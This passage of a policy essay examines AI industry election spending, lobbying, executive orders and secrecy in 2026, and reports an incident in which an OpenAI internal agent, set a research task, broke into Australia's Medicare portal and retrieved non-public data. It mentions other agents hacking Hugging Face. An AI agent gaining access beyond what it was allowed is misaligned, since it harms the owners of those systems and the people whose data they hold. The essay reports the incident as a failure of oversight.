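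Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, but Public First, a rival network that favours regulation, spent more to support him ($15 million according to NDTV Profit, $12 million according to Truthout). Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries.

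Bores's defeat doesn't show that the industry bought the seat, because his side spent more. The $8 million in hostile advertising may still have worked as a warning, because a legislator who reads about it may decide against writing an AI bill. That decision wouldn't show up in any election result. But the network also lost support over the advertising. OpenAI employees objected, Brockman backed out of a further $25 million gift, and Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would not give again.

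Public First reported spending more than $63 million on the midterms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, on condition that the money not pay for elections. Even with that condition, the gift can free up money for elections, because Public First Action can use it for staff and issue campaigns and ask its other donors to pay for elections. Public First Action's television advertisements about AI scams also praised Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey by name.

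Gottheimer co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, which their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up in December 2025 to propose a framework for legislation. The other members are Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee, Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren. Leading the Future endorsed Gottheimer in April although he had no primary opponent. White's *Election results* lists $512,385 in combined support for him from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs. Public First spent $1.6 million helping Foushee beat a progressive challenger, and Conway and his wife gave $58,000 to Lofgren's committees.

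These gifts alone make it hard to tell whether donors change legislators' positions or give to legislators who already agree with them. Truthout says that Lofgren has long sided with the technology industry, so Conway may have been supporting an existing ally. Lieu had warned against rules that might hamper innovation, but in July he co-sponsored a bill that would require companies to build in a way to shut down AI models that go rogue. The gifts to Gottheimer and Foushee suggest that donors on both sides care who drafts the Democrats' proposals. Those proposals matter more now that Democrats are about to control Congress.

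Rival donors also don't oppose each other on every subject. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about safety rules, but both want many more data centres. Voters can hear well-funded arguments on both sides of the debate over safety rules because rich donors disagree about them. Opponents of data centres have to fund their own campaign, and they face the collective action problem Olson described.

### What the win rate means

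Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them had won when NDTV Profit published its count, a success rate of at least 85 percent with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 of them (59 percent) won.

The network's 41 wins out of 48 are less impressive than they look, because members of the House usually win re-election more than nine times in ten and many of the network's candidates were running in safe seats. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. This seems to contradict the network's record, but Stan was probably looking at the competitive races. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much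 For ‘Leading The Future’* also reports that most of the network's competitive candidates lost, and that most of its money went to candidates who were already likely to win.

The network spent the most in the general election on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. NDTV Profit puts the network's spending on her at more than $4.1 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports $4.8 million from a new super PAC closely linked to the network.

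A candidate who wins with a donor's support may still oppose what the donor wants. The network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. But a donor who backs a safe incumbent may care more about getting a hearing than about changing the election result, and a few allies can be enough to stop a bill. Under the Senate's 60-vote rule, 41 senators can block most bills, as the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded supporters of regulation after the election.

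### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

The frontier developers spend much less on federal lobbying than their donors spend on elections. From July to September 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Both were company records. Adding the half-year figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives nine-month totals of $5.64 million for Anthropic and $3.75 million for OpenAI. Meta, a much larger company with many other interests, spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

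Totals for the industry's lobbying spending can differ by source. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together in the third quarter, up 61 percent from a year earlier, but the companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia reports under the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's definition.

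These sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the company spent about $1 of every $8,000 in revenue on federal lobbying.

The 23 technology companies and groups that spend the most on lobbying in Brussels declare a combined €73 million a year, up 57.8 percent since 2020, according to La Notizia's *Lobby Ue, un 2026 da record* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are among the American companies that meet the European Commission most often. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) reports an average of 5.5 Commission meetings for each registered American company since the start of 2025, against 2.4 for each European one. The EU register is voluntary, so its spending figures are probably less reliable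 than those in American filings. But commissioners, senior officials and the members of parliament who steer legislation must publish their meetings with lobbyists, so European voters can find out who talked to whom more easily than American voters can. American filings name the bills and agencies a company lobbied on but not the people it met or what it asked for.

### Whether money changes outcomes

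The best-known test of who influences American policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked people whether they favoured a specific policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They estimated the views of people at the median and the 90th percentile of income, and scored the positions of major interest groups.

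Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people, taken alone, predicted policy quite well. When they added the views of the affluent and the positions of interest groups to the same statistical model, the weight on middle-income views fell to 0.03, against 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that ordinary citizens mostly get what they want when the affluent want it too.

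The critics' main point is that affluent and middle-income Americans seldom disagree. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of both groups were on the same side in about 90 percent of cases. In the 185 cases where they differed, the affluent won 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Omar Bashir argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that a model with such similar measures of the two groups' preferences can badly underestimate the influence of the middle. He also noted that the whole model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

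These criticisms weaken the claim that ordinary citizens have almost no influence. They have less effect on the finding about interest groups, whose positions had little correlation with what average citizens wanted. But that finding is still a correlation, and groups may side with policies that would have succeeded anyway. People at the 90th income percentile are also comfortable professionals, much less wealthy than the few donors who funded Leading the Future.

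Studies of campaign money alone find less influence. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of votes in Congress in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In about three quarters of the estimates, contributions had no significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. But studies of votes could miss earlier influence, because votes come late in a bill's life and most bills never reach one.

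Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get more access to officials in an experiment reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its members in the district, randomly describing the attendees as either local constituents or donors. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when the attendees were described as donors. This is good evidence that contributions increase access, but it cannot show whether the meetings change what legislators decide.

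In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared fights over company takeover rules in several rich countries and concluded that managers usually win when voters are not paying attention. The American evidence from 2026 fits this conclusion. Industry money did poorly in the high-profile, competitive races, while OpenAI lobbied for protection from antitrust law when competitors share information, a subject few voters follow.

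### Small effects that pay well

In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), the economist Karam Kang studied energy companies' lobbying on the energy bills of the 2007–2008 Congress. She modelled the companies as players who choose how much to spend for or against each policy. She estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on a policy's chance of becoming law, but that the average return on lobbying spending was over 130 percent.

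The imaginary safety rule shows how both can be true. Suppose the rule has a 20 percent chance of passing, and a company that would lose $2 billion if it passed spends $1 million against it. The chance falls to 19.88 percent. The company's expected loss drops from $400 million to $397.6 million, a gain of $2.4 million and a net return of 140 percent.

A researcher would struggle to detect any effect. Among 1,000 such rules, about 200 would pass without the lobbying and about 199 with it, while chance would typically move the count by a dozen or so. Researchers should therefore expect a weak link between money and laws even when lobbying is an excellent investment. The other four companies also save $9.6 million between them without paying anything, which is one reason companies may spend less than their stakes would justify.

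Lobbying in this example still harms the public. The company's $1 million costs the public $24 million in expected benefits, and similarly small effects on many bills add up. Kang's estimate covers one industry in one Congress, and only policies that somebody had proposed. It therefore leaves out laws that legislators never wrote because they feared losing investment or facing a super PAC.

### Whether there was much accountability to lose

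One objection is that democracies never held private economic power to account, so AI has little accountability to erode. Much of this argument comes from Lindblom, who thought that the large corporation "fits oddly into democratic theory". Voters never chose the managers who closed a steelworks, for example. The AI industry's political spending in 2026 also looks ordinary, since Fairshake alone spent $166 million, more than the two AI networks combined.

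There was no golden age, but legislatures achieved more than the objection implies. Congress gave workers a legal right to bargain collectively in 1935 and imposed national air pollution standards in 1970, both against strong business opposition. In *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), the political scientist David Vogel showed that American business lost many such fights between the mid-1960s and mid-1970s before it organised and recovered. Business power would not rise and fall like this if it were simply built into capitalism.

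The objection also concerns decisions that were already private. A company largely decides for itself when to release a model, and Congress has little established control there to lose. But Medicare's payment rules, export licences and CHIPS Act spending are public decisions, which Congress already had the right to make or review. A company that gains influence over them reduces existing accountability, even if voters never had much control over its other business.

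## How decisions move from legislatures to executive orders, voluntary agreements and emergency powers

The executive can take a decision away from the legislature by acting first, without anyone having to lobby legislators. This usually starts when someone in government claims that a matter is too urgent for ordinary lawmaking, citing economic growth, rivalry with China or danger from AI. The president or prime minister then acts alone, through an order or a deal with companies. A new body that reports only to the executive takes over the work, and over time people come to treat the arrangement as normal.

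Each step in moving a decision out of the legislature can be lawful, but the legislature must then undo an existing arrangement, which in the United States is much harder than preventing one. Because the president can veto a repeal, 34 senators can preserve an arrangement that would have needed 60 votes in the Senate to create by legislation.

### The June order and the letters that followed

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026, but pulled out. He said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had reportedly heard from his former adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

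Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June (Federal Register, 2026). He told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a military intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", and may help choose those partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance, and it cites no particular statute as authority for the scheme.

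The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pointed out that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined. The order also relied on money Congress had already approved, even though it created new work such as a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Congress therefore had no new spending request through which to examine the plan.

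The scheme did not stay voluntary in practice. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis.

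Lutnick relied mainly on a 2018 export control law. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law novel, because the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access. Congress may only have wanted to remove doubt about whether the department already had that power, but the department acted without waiting for the bill to pass. One of Anthropic's customers sued. According to DW, Lutnick lifted the controls in return for promises that included proactively detecting security risks, and Anthropic then restored access at the start of July.

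On 26 June, OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with officials. Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). In public he said that extensive testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*). Lutnick had reportedly warned him against releasing the model without approval (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*).

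The danger was real, since Anthropic's unrestricted models could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and Congress could hardly have passed a law in the two weeks before a launch. But Trump had signed an order that ruled out compulsory preclearance, and within a month OpenAI was going through a very similar process. A company finds it hard to refuse a request from an official who has just caused a rival to shut down its models.

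Congress could read the June order, question officials about it and try to legislate against it. It could do much less about the delay of GPT-5.6. No law required anyone to send a committee the request to OpenAI, so members learned of it from the company and the press. OpenAI expected the delay to last a few weeks, less time than Congress would have needed to pass a bill reversing it. The order was ordinary executive policy, but the decisions made alongside it bypassed Congress.

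In August the White House completed a framework that was supposed to make these reviews regular. Companies had marked up a draft. Officials showed them the final text at a meeting but did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The test and threshold are classified. The framework is not, but a White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

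*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes objections from critics who want more regulation and critics who want less. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute complained of a "de facto licensing regime". The government may have good reason to hide test questions from attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to the procedure, such as who reviews a model and for how long. Companies had been able to edit the procedure, which most legislators could not read.

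### An accord without a law

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's new name for AI. The six leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

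In the one-page text, each company promises to monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator both check that these controls work. A board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, quotes the text at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), including its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

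The accord imposes no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and method. In Bovens's terms, the companies have informal duties to forums that are inside the companies or hired by them. No elected body receives the reports or can punish a failure.

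Still, a public promise can acquire some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), adds that voluntary commitments may over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Judges might then hold a careless developer to a standard that Congress had no part in writing.

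The accord took no existing decision away from Congress, which can still read it, call the executives to a hearing and pass a stricter law if it has the votes. It is therefore a weaker example of a bypass than the GPT-5.6 delay, and is more likely to reduce the pressure on legislators to act. President Biden obtained similar promises from AI companies in July and September 2023, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes such frameworks as a common approach to federal AI policy. Presidents from both parties have now used voluntary promises, and three years after the first set, Congress still has not required companies to report serious incidents.

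### Companies that asked for a law

The president chose to let AI companies police themselves, but several of them called for legislation, which suggests that they were not simply trying to escape legislatures. In June OpenAI argued in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that choices about frontier AI should go through "democratic processes". Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI wanted "reverse federalism", meaning a national law built from recent and pending state laws. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", in a statement that EIN Presswire carried in *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

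The companies had their own reasons for making these requests. A single federal law could spare OpenAI from stricter state laws later, and Anthropic made its request while a private directive had its best models switched off. The industry was also divided, since technology leaders had reportedly helped get the May order withdrawn. Yet the requests count against the idea that companies and the executive always conspire to keep legislators out. In 2026 it was often the executive that preferred to work without a law, because it could then treat each company as it liked.

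Congress was also considering its own bills. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, two days after the president's order, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026). The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-sponsors, would require independent evaluation and risk management and put a civilian agency in charge. Congress was still considering it in late October. A president who opposes a law can discourage his party from voting for it, but Congress had been slow to legislate under Biden too.

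### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on his social network on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders helped fund Leading the Future.

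The Force must coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027. Trump told it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, but did not list Congress.

The announcement does not give the Force power to make rules or impose fines, but its leaders have such powers in their main jobs, and those could matter more than the report. Ferguson's agency is among those investigating the AI industry, while he helps to lead a body that is supposed to keep America ahead in AI. On 5 November, the Justice Department set up its own unit to protect American AI from fraudsters and foreign states. Attorney General Todd Blanche described the unit as a partner of Clayton's Force, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*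 (2026).

A congressional committee can summon Clayton or Ferguson, because their offices require Senate confirmation. It would have more trouble summoning Wiles, because the chief of staff needs no confirmation and presidents of both parties have claimed that their closest aides cannot be forced to testify. Members can therefore ask what an agency did but may not learn what the White House told it to do. No statute created the Force, so Congress has no mandate to amend, but it could refuse to fund the work. A spending ban would still need the president's signature, but Congress can put it in a budget bill that he wants to sign.

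The executive sometimes still has to go back to Congress. On 29 September Trump also ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. Only Congress can change the statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which other laws rely on, so the president's science adviser had until late November to draft a new definition as proposed legislation. Arnold & Porter note that the order does not require anyone to publish the draft.

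### Overriding state laws

Congress has been more decisive about whether states may regulate AI, but the executive kept pursuing a ban on state regulation after Congress rejected it. In May 2025 the House voted to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, offered a Senate version that tied the ban to a $500 million federal fund for AI infrastructure. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared it would cancel her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, according to Mind Matters (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December.

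Within days Trump signed an order with much the same goal. He told the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose part of their money from a $42 billion broadband programme, which Congress had created in 2021 without any condition about AI. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override the states, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

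An executive order cannot cancel a state law. That takes a federal statute, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so Trump's December order mainly put pressure on states. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. In the order, Trump had suggested arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork although most of the affected farmers were in other states.

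A lawsuit is a much better process than a private letter because a judge decides it and must give reasons in public. The threat to states' broadband money is more troubling. Congress never agreed to it, and a state legislator who fears losing the money may drop a bill that no court would have struck down.

The White House also went back to Congress in March 2026 with a legislative framework. Supporters of a federal law disagree over what should replace the state laws. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, for instance, would override state laws but also impose new duties on developers and let state attorneys general and private citizens sue them, according to Jones Walker, another law firm. State legislators did not wait, and in October California enacted laws on who may audit AI systems. State laws can check Washington's power, and overriding them without a replacement would remove that check.

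### Energy emergencies and data centres

Trump declared a national emergency over electricity on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but none of the AI orders of 2026 declared one. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare an emergency and then use special powers granted by other statutes. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress could originally end one by a vote of both chambers, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such votes must go to the president like any other bill. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force because every president since has renewed it.

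Trump justified the energy emergency by citing high prices and an unreliable grid. He defined energy to include oil, gas, coal, uranium and hydropower but left out wind and solar power, which is strange if the problem is a shortage. Supporters reply that the grid needs plants that can run at any hour. The Interior Department then cut its environmental reviews of energy projects from the usual months or years to 14 days, or 28 days for the most complex. In February 2025 Democratic senators forced a vote on ending the emergency and lost by 52 to 47. Congress questioned the declaration but declined to reverse it, as the Senate did with WISeR. Even if two or three Republicans had switched sides, Trump could have vetoed the resolution.

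In April 2025, Trump ordered wider use of emergency powers to keep power plants running and named AI data centres as a cause of rising demand. The next month, the Energy Department used a 1935 law to stop a coal plant in West Olive, Michigan, from closing eight days later, as its owner and the state's regulators had planned. The order could last only 90 days, but the department renewed it in August and November. Running the plant for the first five weeks cost the company a net $29 million, which it expected to recover from customers across the region. Forecasters had warned that the Midwest might run short of power that summer, so the first order had some basis. But each renewal makes it look more like energy policy, which state regulators and legislators would normally decide.

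In July 2025 Trump also ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and to offer federal land for them. But on private land, a developer usually needs approval from a city or county. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre project after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer went ahead with a plan outside the city. According to Data Center Watch, a research group, local opposition blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. These figures are based on the projects' announced values, and many of the delayed projects may still go ahead.

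Local councils pass the three tests better than any of the federal arrangements, because residents can read the application, question the developer at a hearing and vote out the councillors. In November 2026 Trump wrote that data centres "are GOLD, and only foolish leadership will say 'NO'", and offered to work with states that wanted them. The post, which RadarOnline reproduced in *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), was an attempt to persuade states, not an order. Local zoning rules generally do not bind the federal government on its own land, so it can build data centres there without a local vote.

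According to Fox News, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, also asked Congress to codify one voluntary agreement, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which technology companies promised to pay for the power their data centres need. Voters notice their electricity bills, which may explain why the White House wanted a statute here but not for the safety of AI models.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

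The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt count at least 137 countries that were under a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. Erosion is rare in any single year, so even with this relative increase, most emergencies end without it.

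Weak democracies may also declare more emergencies, and this alone could produce such a gap. Suppose researchers observe strong democracies for 800 years and weak ones for 200. Each year, strong democracies have a 2 percent chance of eroding and weak ones 8 percent, whether or not there is an emergency. Strong democracies are under emergency 5 percent of the time and weak ones 25 percent. The researchers would then expect 4.8 cases of erosion in 90 emergency years (5.3 percent) and 27.2 in the other 910 years (3.0 percent). The rate of erosion would be 78 percent higher in emergency years, even though emergencies had no effect on it.

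Lührmann and Rooney adjusted for measurable differences between countries, which reduces this problem. But they could not measure everything, such as a leader's private plan to stay in power. A leader with such a plan may declare an emergency to carry it out. Tighter emergency rules would then help protect democracy only if he could not find another way to stay in power.

In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments are more likely to declare a state of emergency after more terrorist attacks, less likely to do so in election years, and generally more repressive after declaring one. The election effect suggests that governments expect voters to dislike emergencies. In *You Don’t Always Get What You’d Expect* (2018), they found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions give the executive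 greater advantages in an emergency. They had expected the opposite, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Alternatively, poor administration could lead to both sweeping powers and more deaths.

The pandemic offered a better comparison, because nearly every country faced the same threat within a few months. For *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), Amanda Edgell, Jean Lachapelle and colleagues scored 144 countries on how far their emergency measures violated democratic standards. Violations included measures without a time limit, restrictions on the legislature and limits on the media. Governments that committed more violations did not have lower death rates from Covid-19. Repressive governments may have hidden deaths, but that should have made their results look better. The finding undercuts the claim that a government must weaken its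 parliament and press to act effectively, though it doesn't mean that emergency measures were useless.

These studies are about formal emergencies, most of which suspend rights or expand police powers. A 90-day order to a coal plant is much milder, and the accord with AI companies is not an emergency measure. The evidence applies to these two cases only because in them, too, the executive acts first and the legislature has to catch up. It applies more directly to proposals to declare an AI emergency. When Senator Sanders calls AI a national emergency, he wants Congress to act, but under the 1976 law a formal declaration would give new powers to the president.

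### Whether an elected president is enough

Americans elected Trump, and he is entitled to direct the executive branch. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that presidential control makes government more accountable, because voters know who is in charge and cannot easily follow hundreds of agencies. On this view, the Super Intelligence Force is an improvement because it makes one official responsible for a policy that many agencies share. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule went further in *The Executive Unbound* (2011), arguing that legislatures know too little and move too slowly to control a modern executive, and that elections and public opinion are the real limits on it.

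Elections give voters little control over any single decision. A voter in 2028 cannot use one vote both to reward Trump for his tax policy and to punish him for the GPT-5.6 delay, and the Constitution bars him from another term anyway. Kagan's argument also depends on voters knowing what the president did, so it supports published orders but not an unpublished framework or a phone call to a chief executive.

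Legislatures also represent people who voted against the president. Trump won just under half of the popular vote in 2024, and the people who voted against him have representatives in Congress but not in the White House. Those representatives can propose amendments, question witnesses and make the majority defend a bill in public. Statutes also last longer than executive orders. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and the next president can revoke the June order just as easily. Legislatures can act quickly when they need to, as Congress did in 2008 when it passed the bank rescue about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it.

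American law has a test for weighing the two claims. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize factories and had decided not to.

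The June order falls in the uncertain middle because Congress had been silent on reviewing AI models, and legislators who never passed a bill share the blame for that. The legality of the letter to Anthropic depends on whether the 2018 export law covers access to a model, which a court would have to decide. The attempt to override state laws comes closest to Truman's position, because the Senate had rejected a ban on such laws by 99 votes to 1 five months earlier. But rejecting the ban did not forbid the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress has never forbidden the president to do so. The threat to withhold broadband money is much harder to defend, because Congress has power over spending.

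## How secrecy and dependence on suppliers keep elected bodies from judging AI decisions

Congress can refuse funding, summon officials and repeal laws, but only on matters it knows about and understands. Much of the information about AI never reaches legislators, because developers keep some of what they know about their models to themselves, and agencies buy systems that they cannot inspect or must keep secret. Legislators often lack the staff to understand the information they do get. An agency may also depend so heavily on a supplier that stopping a programme would do more damage than continuing it.

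### What developers keep to themselves

AI companies often use their newest models internally before selling them, and may never sell some. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment, meaning that only a system's developer can use it. They cite the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, for the view that "very little is publicly known" about the practice. Companies have a commercial reason to keep quiet, since the owner of a model that speeds up AI research may gain more by keeping it than by selling it.

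Laws may already cover some of the ways companies use AI models internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deployment" could be read to include internal use. But a regulator would have to adopt that reading and then find out which models a company was using.

Under one proposal, companies would describe their internal models' abilities and safety measures to selected government agencies before using the models. Governments might offer energy and better security in return. This would help the agencies, but legislators would learn nothing about the models from it unless the agencies told them.

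### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to do a task in many steps, such as searching websites and running code. OpenAI had asked this agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

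Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. Services Australia, the agency in the table, runs Medicare.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
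| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 6 October | A parliamentary committee questions OpenAI | 109 |
| 23 November | The government tables the emails and texts | 157 |

For about the first 54 days, OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done. It found the incident while reviewing old test and training runs, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Services Australia could not repair a flaw it did not know about, so anyone else who found it could have used it.

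Australia did not learn of the breach until 29 days after OpenAI did. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The delay kept the agency from repairing its server sooner. It also left ministers seeking investment in Australia from American AI companies unaware that one of those companies had a breach to explain.

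The Australian government was responsible for the next nine days of delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The country's AI Safety Institute and its cyber security coordinator heard nothing until 19 September, so they could not warn other agencies before then, although OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

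By the hearing, parliament could only examine events that were long over. Sam Altman declined to appear, and an Australian committee has no practical way to compel a witness who lives in California. Kwon apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Members questioned him seven weeks before the government tabled the correspondence, which Senator Fatima Payman had requested.

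The hearing had some effect. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and said it would support mandatory reporting. A reporting law would cover the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the breach, but it would not shorten the 54 days before that unless it also required companies to monitor their own agents.

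### What agencies cannot open and legislators cannot follow

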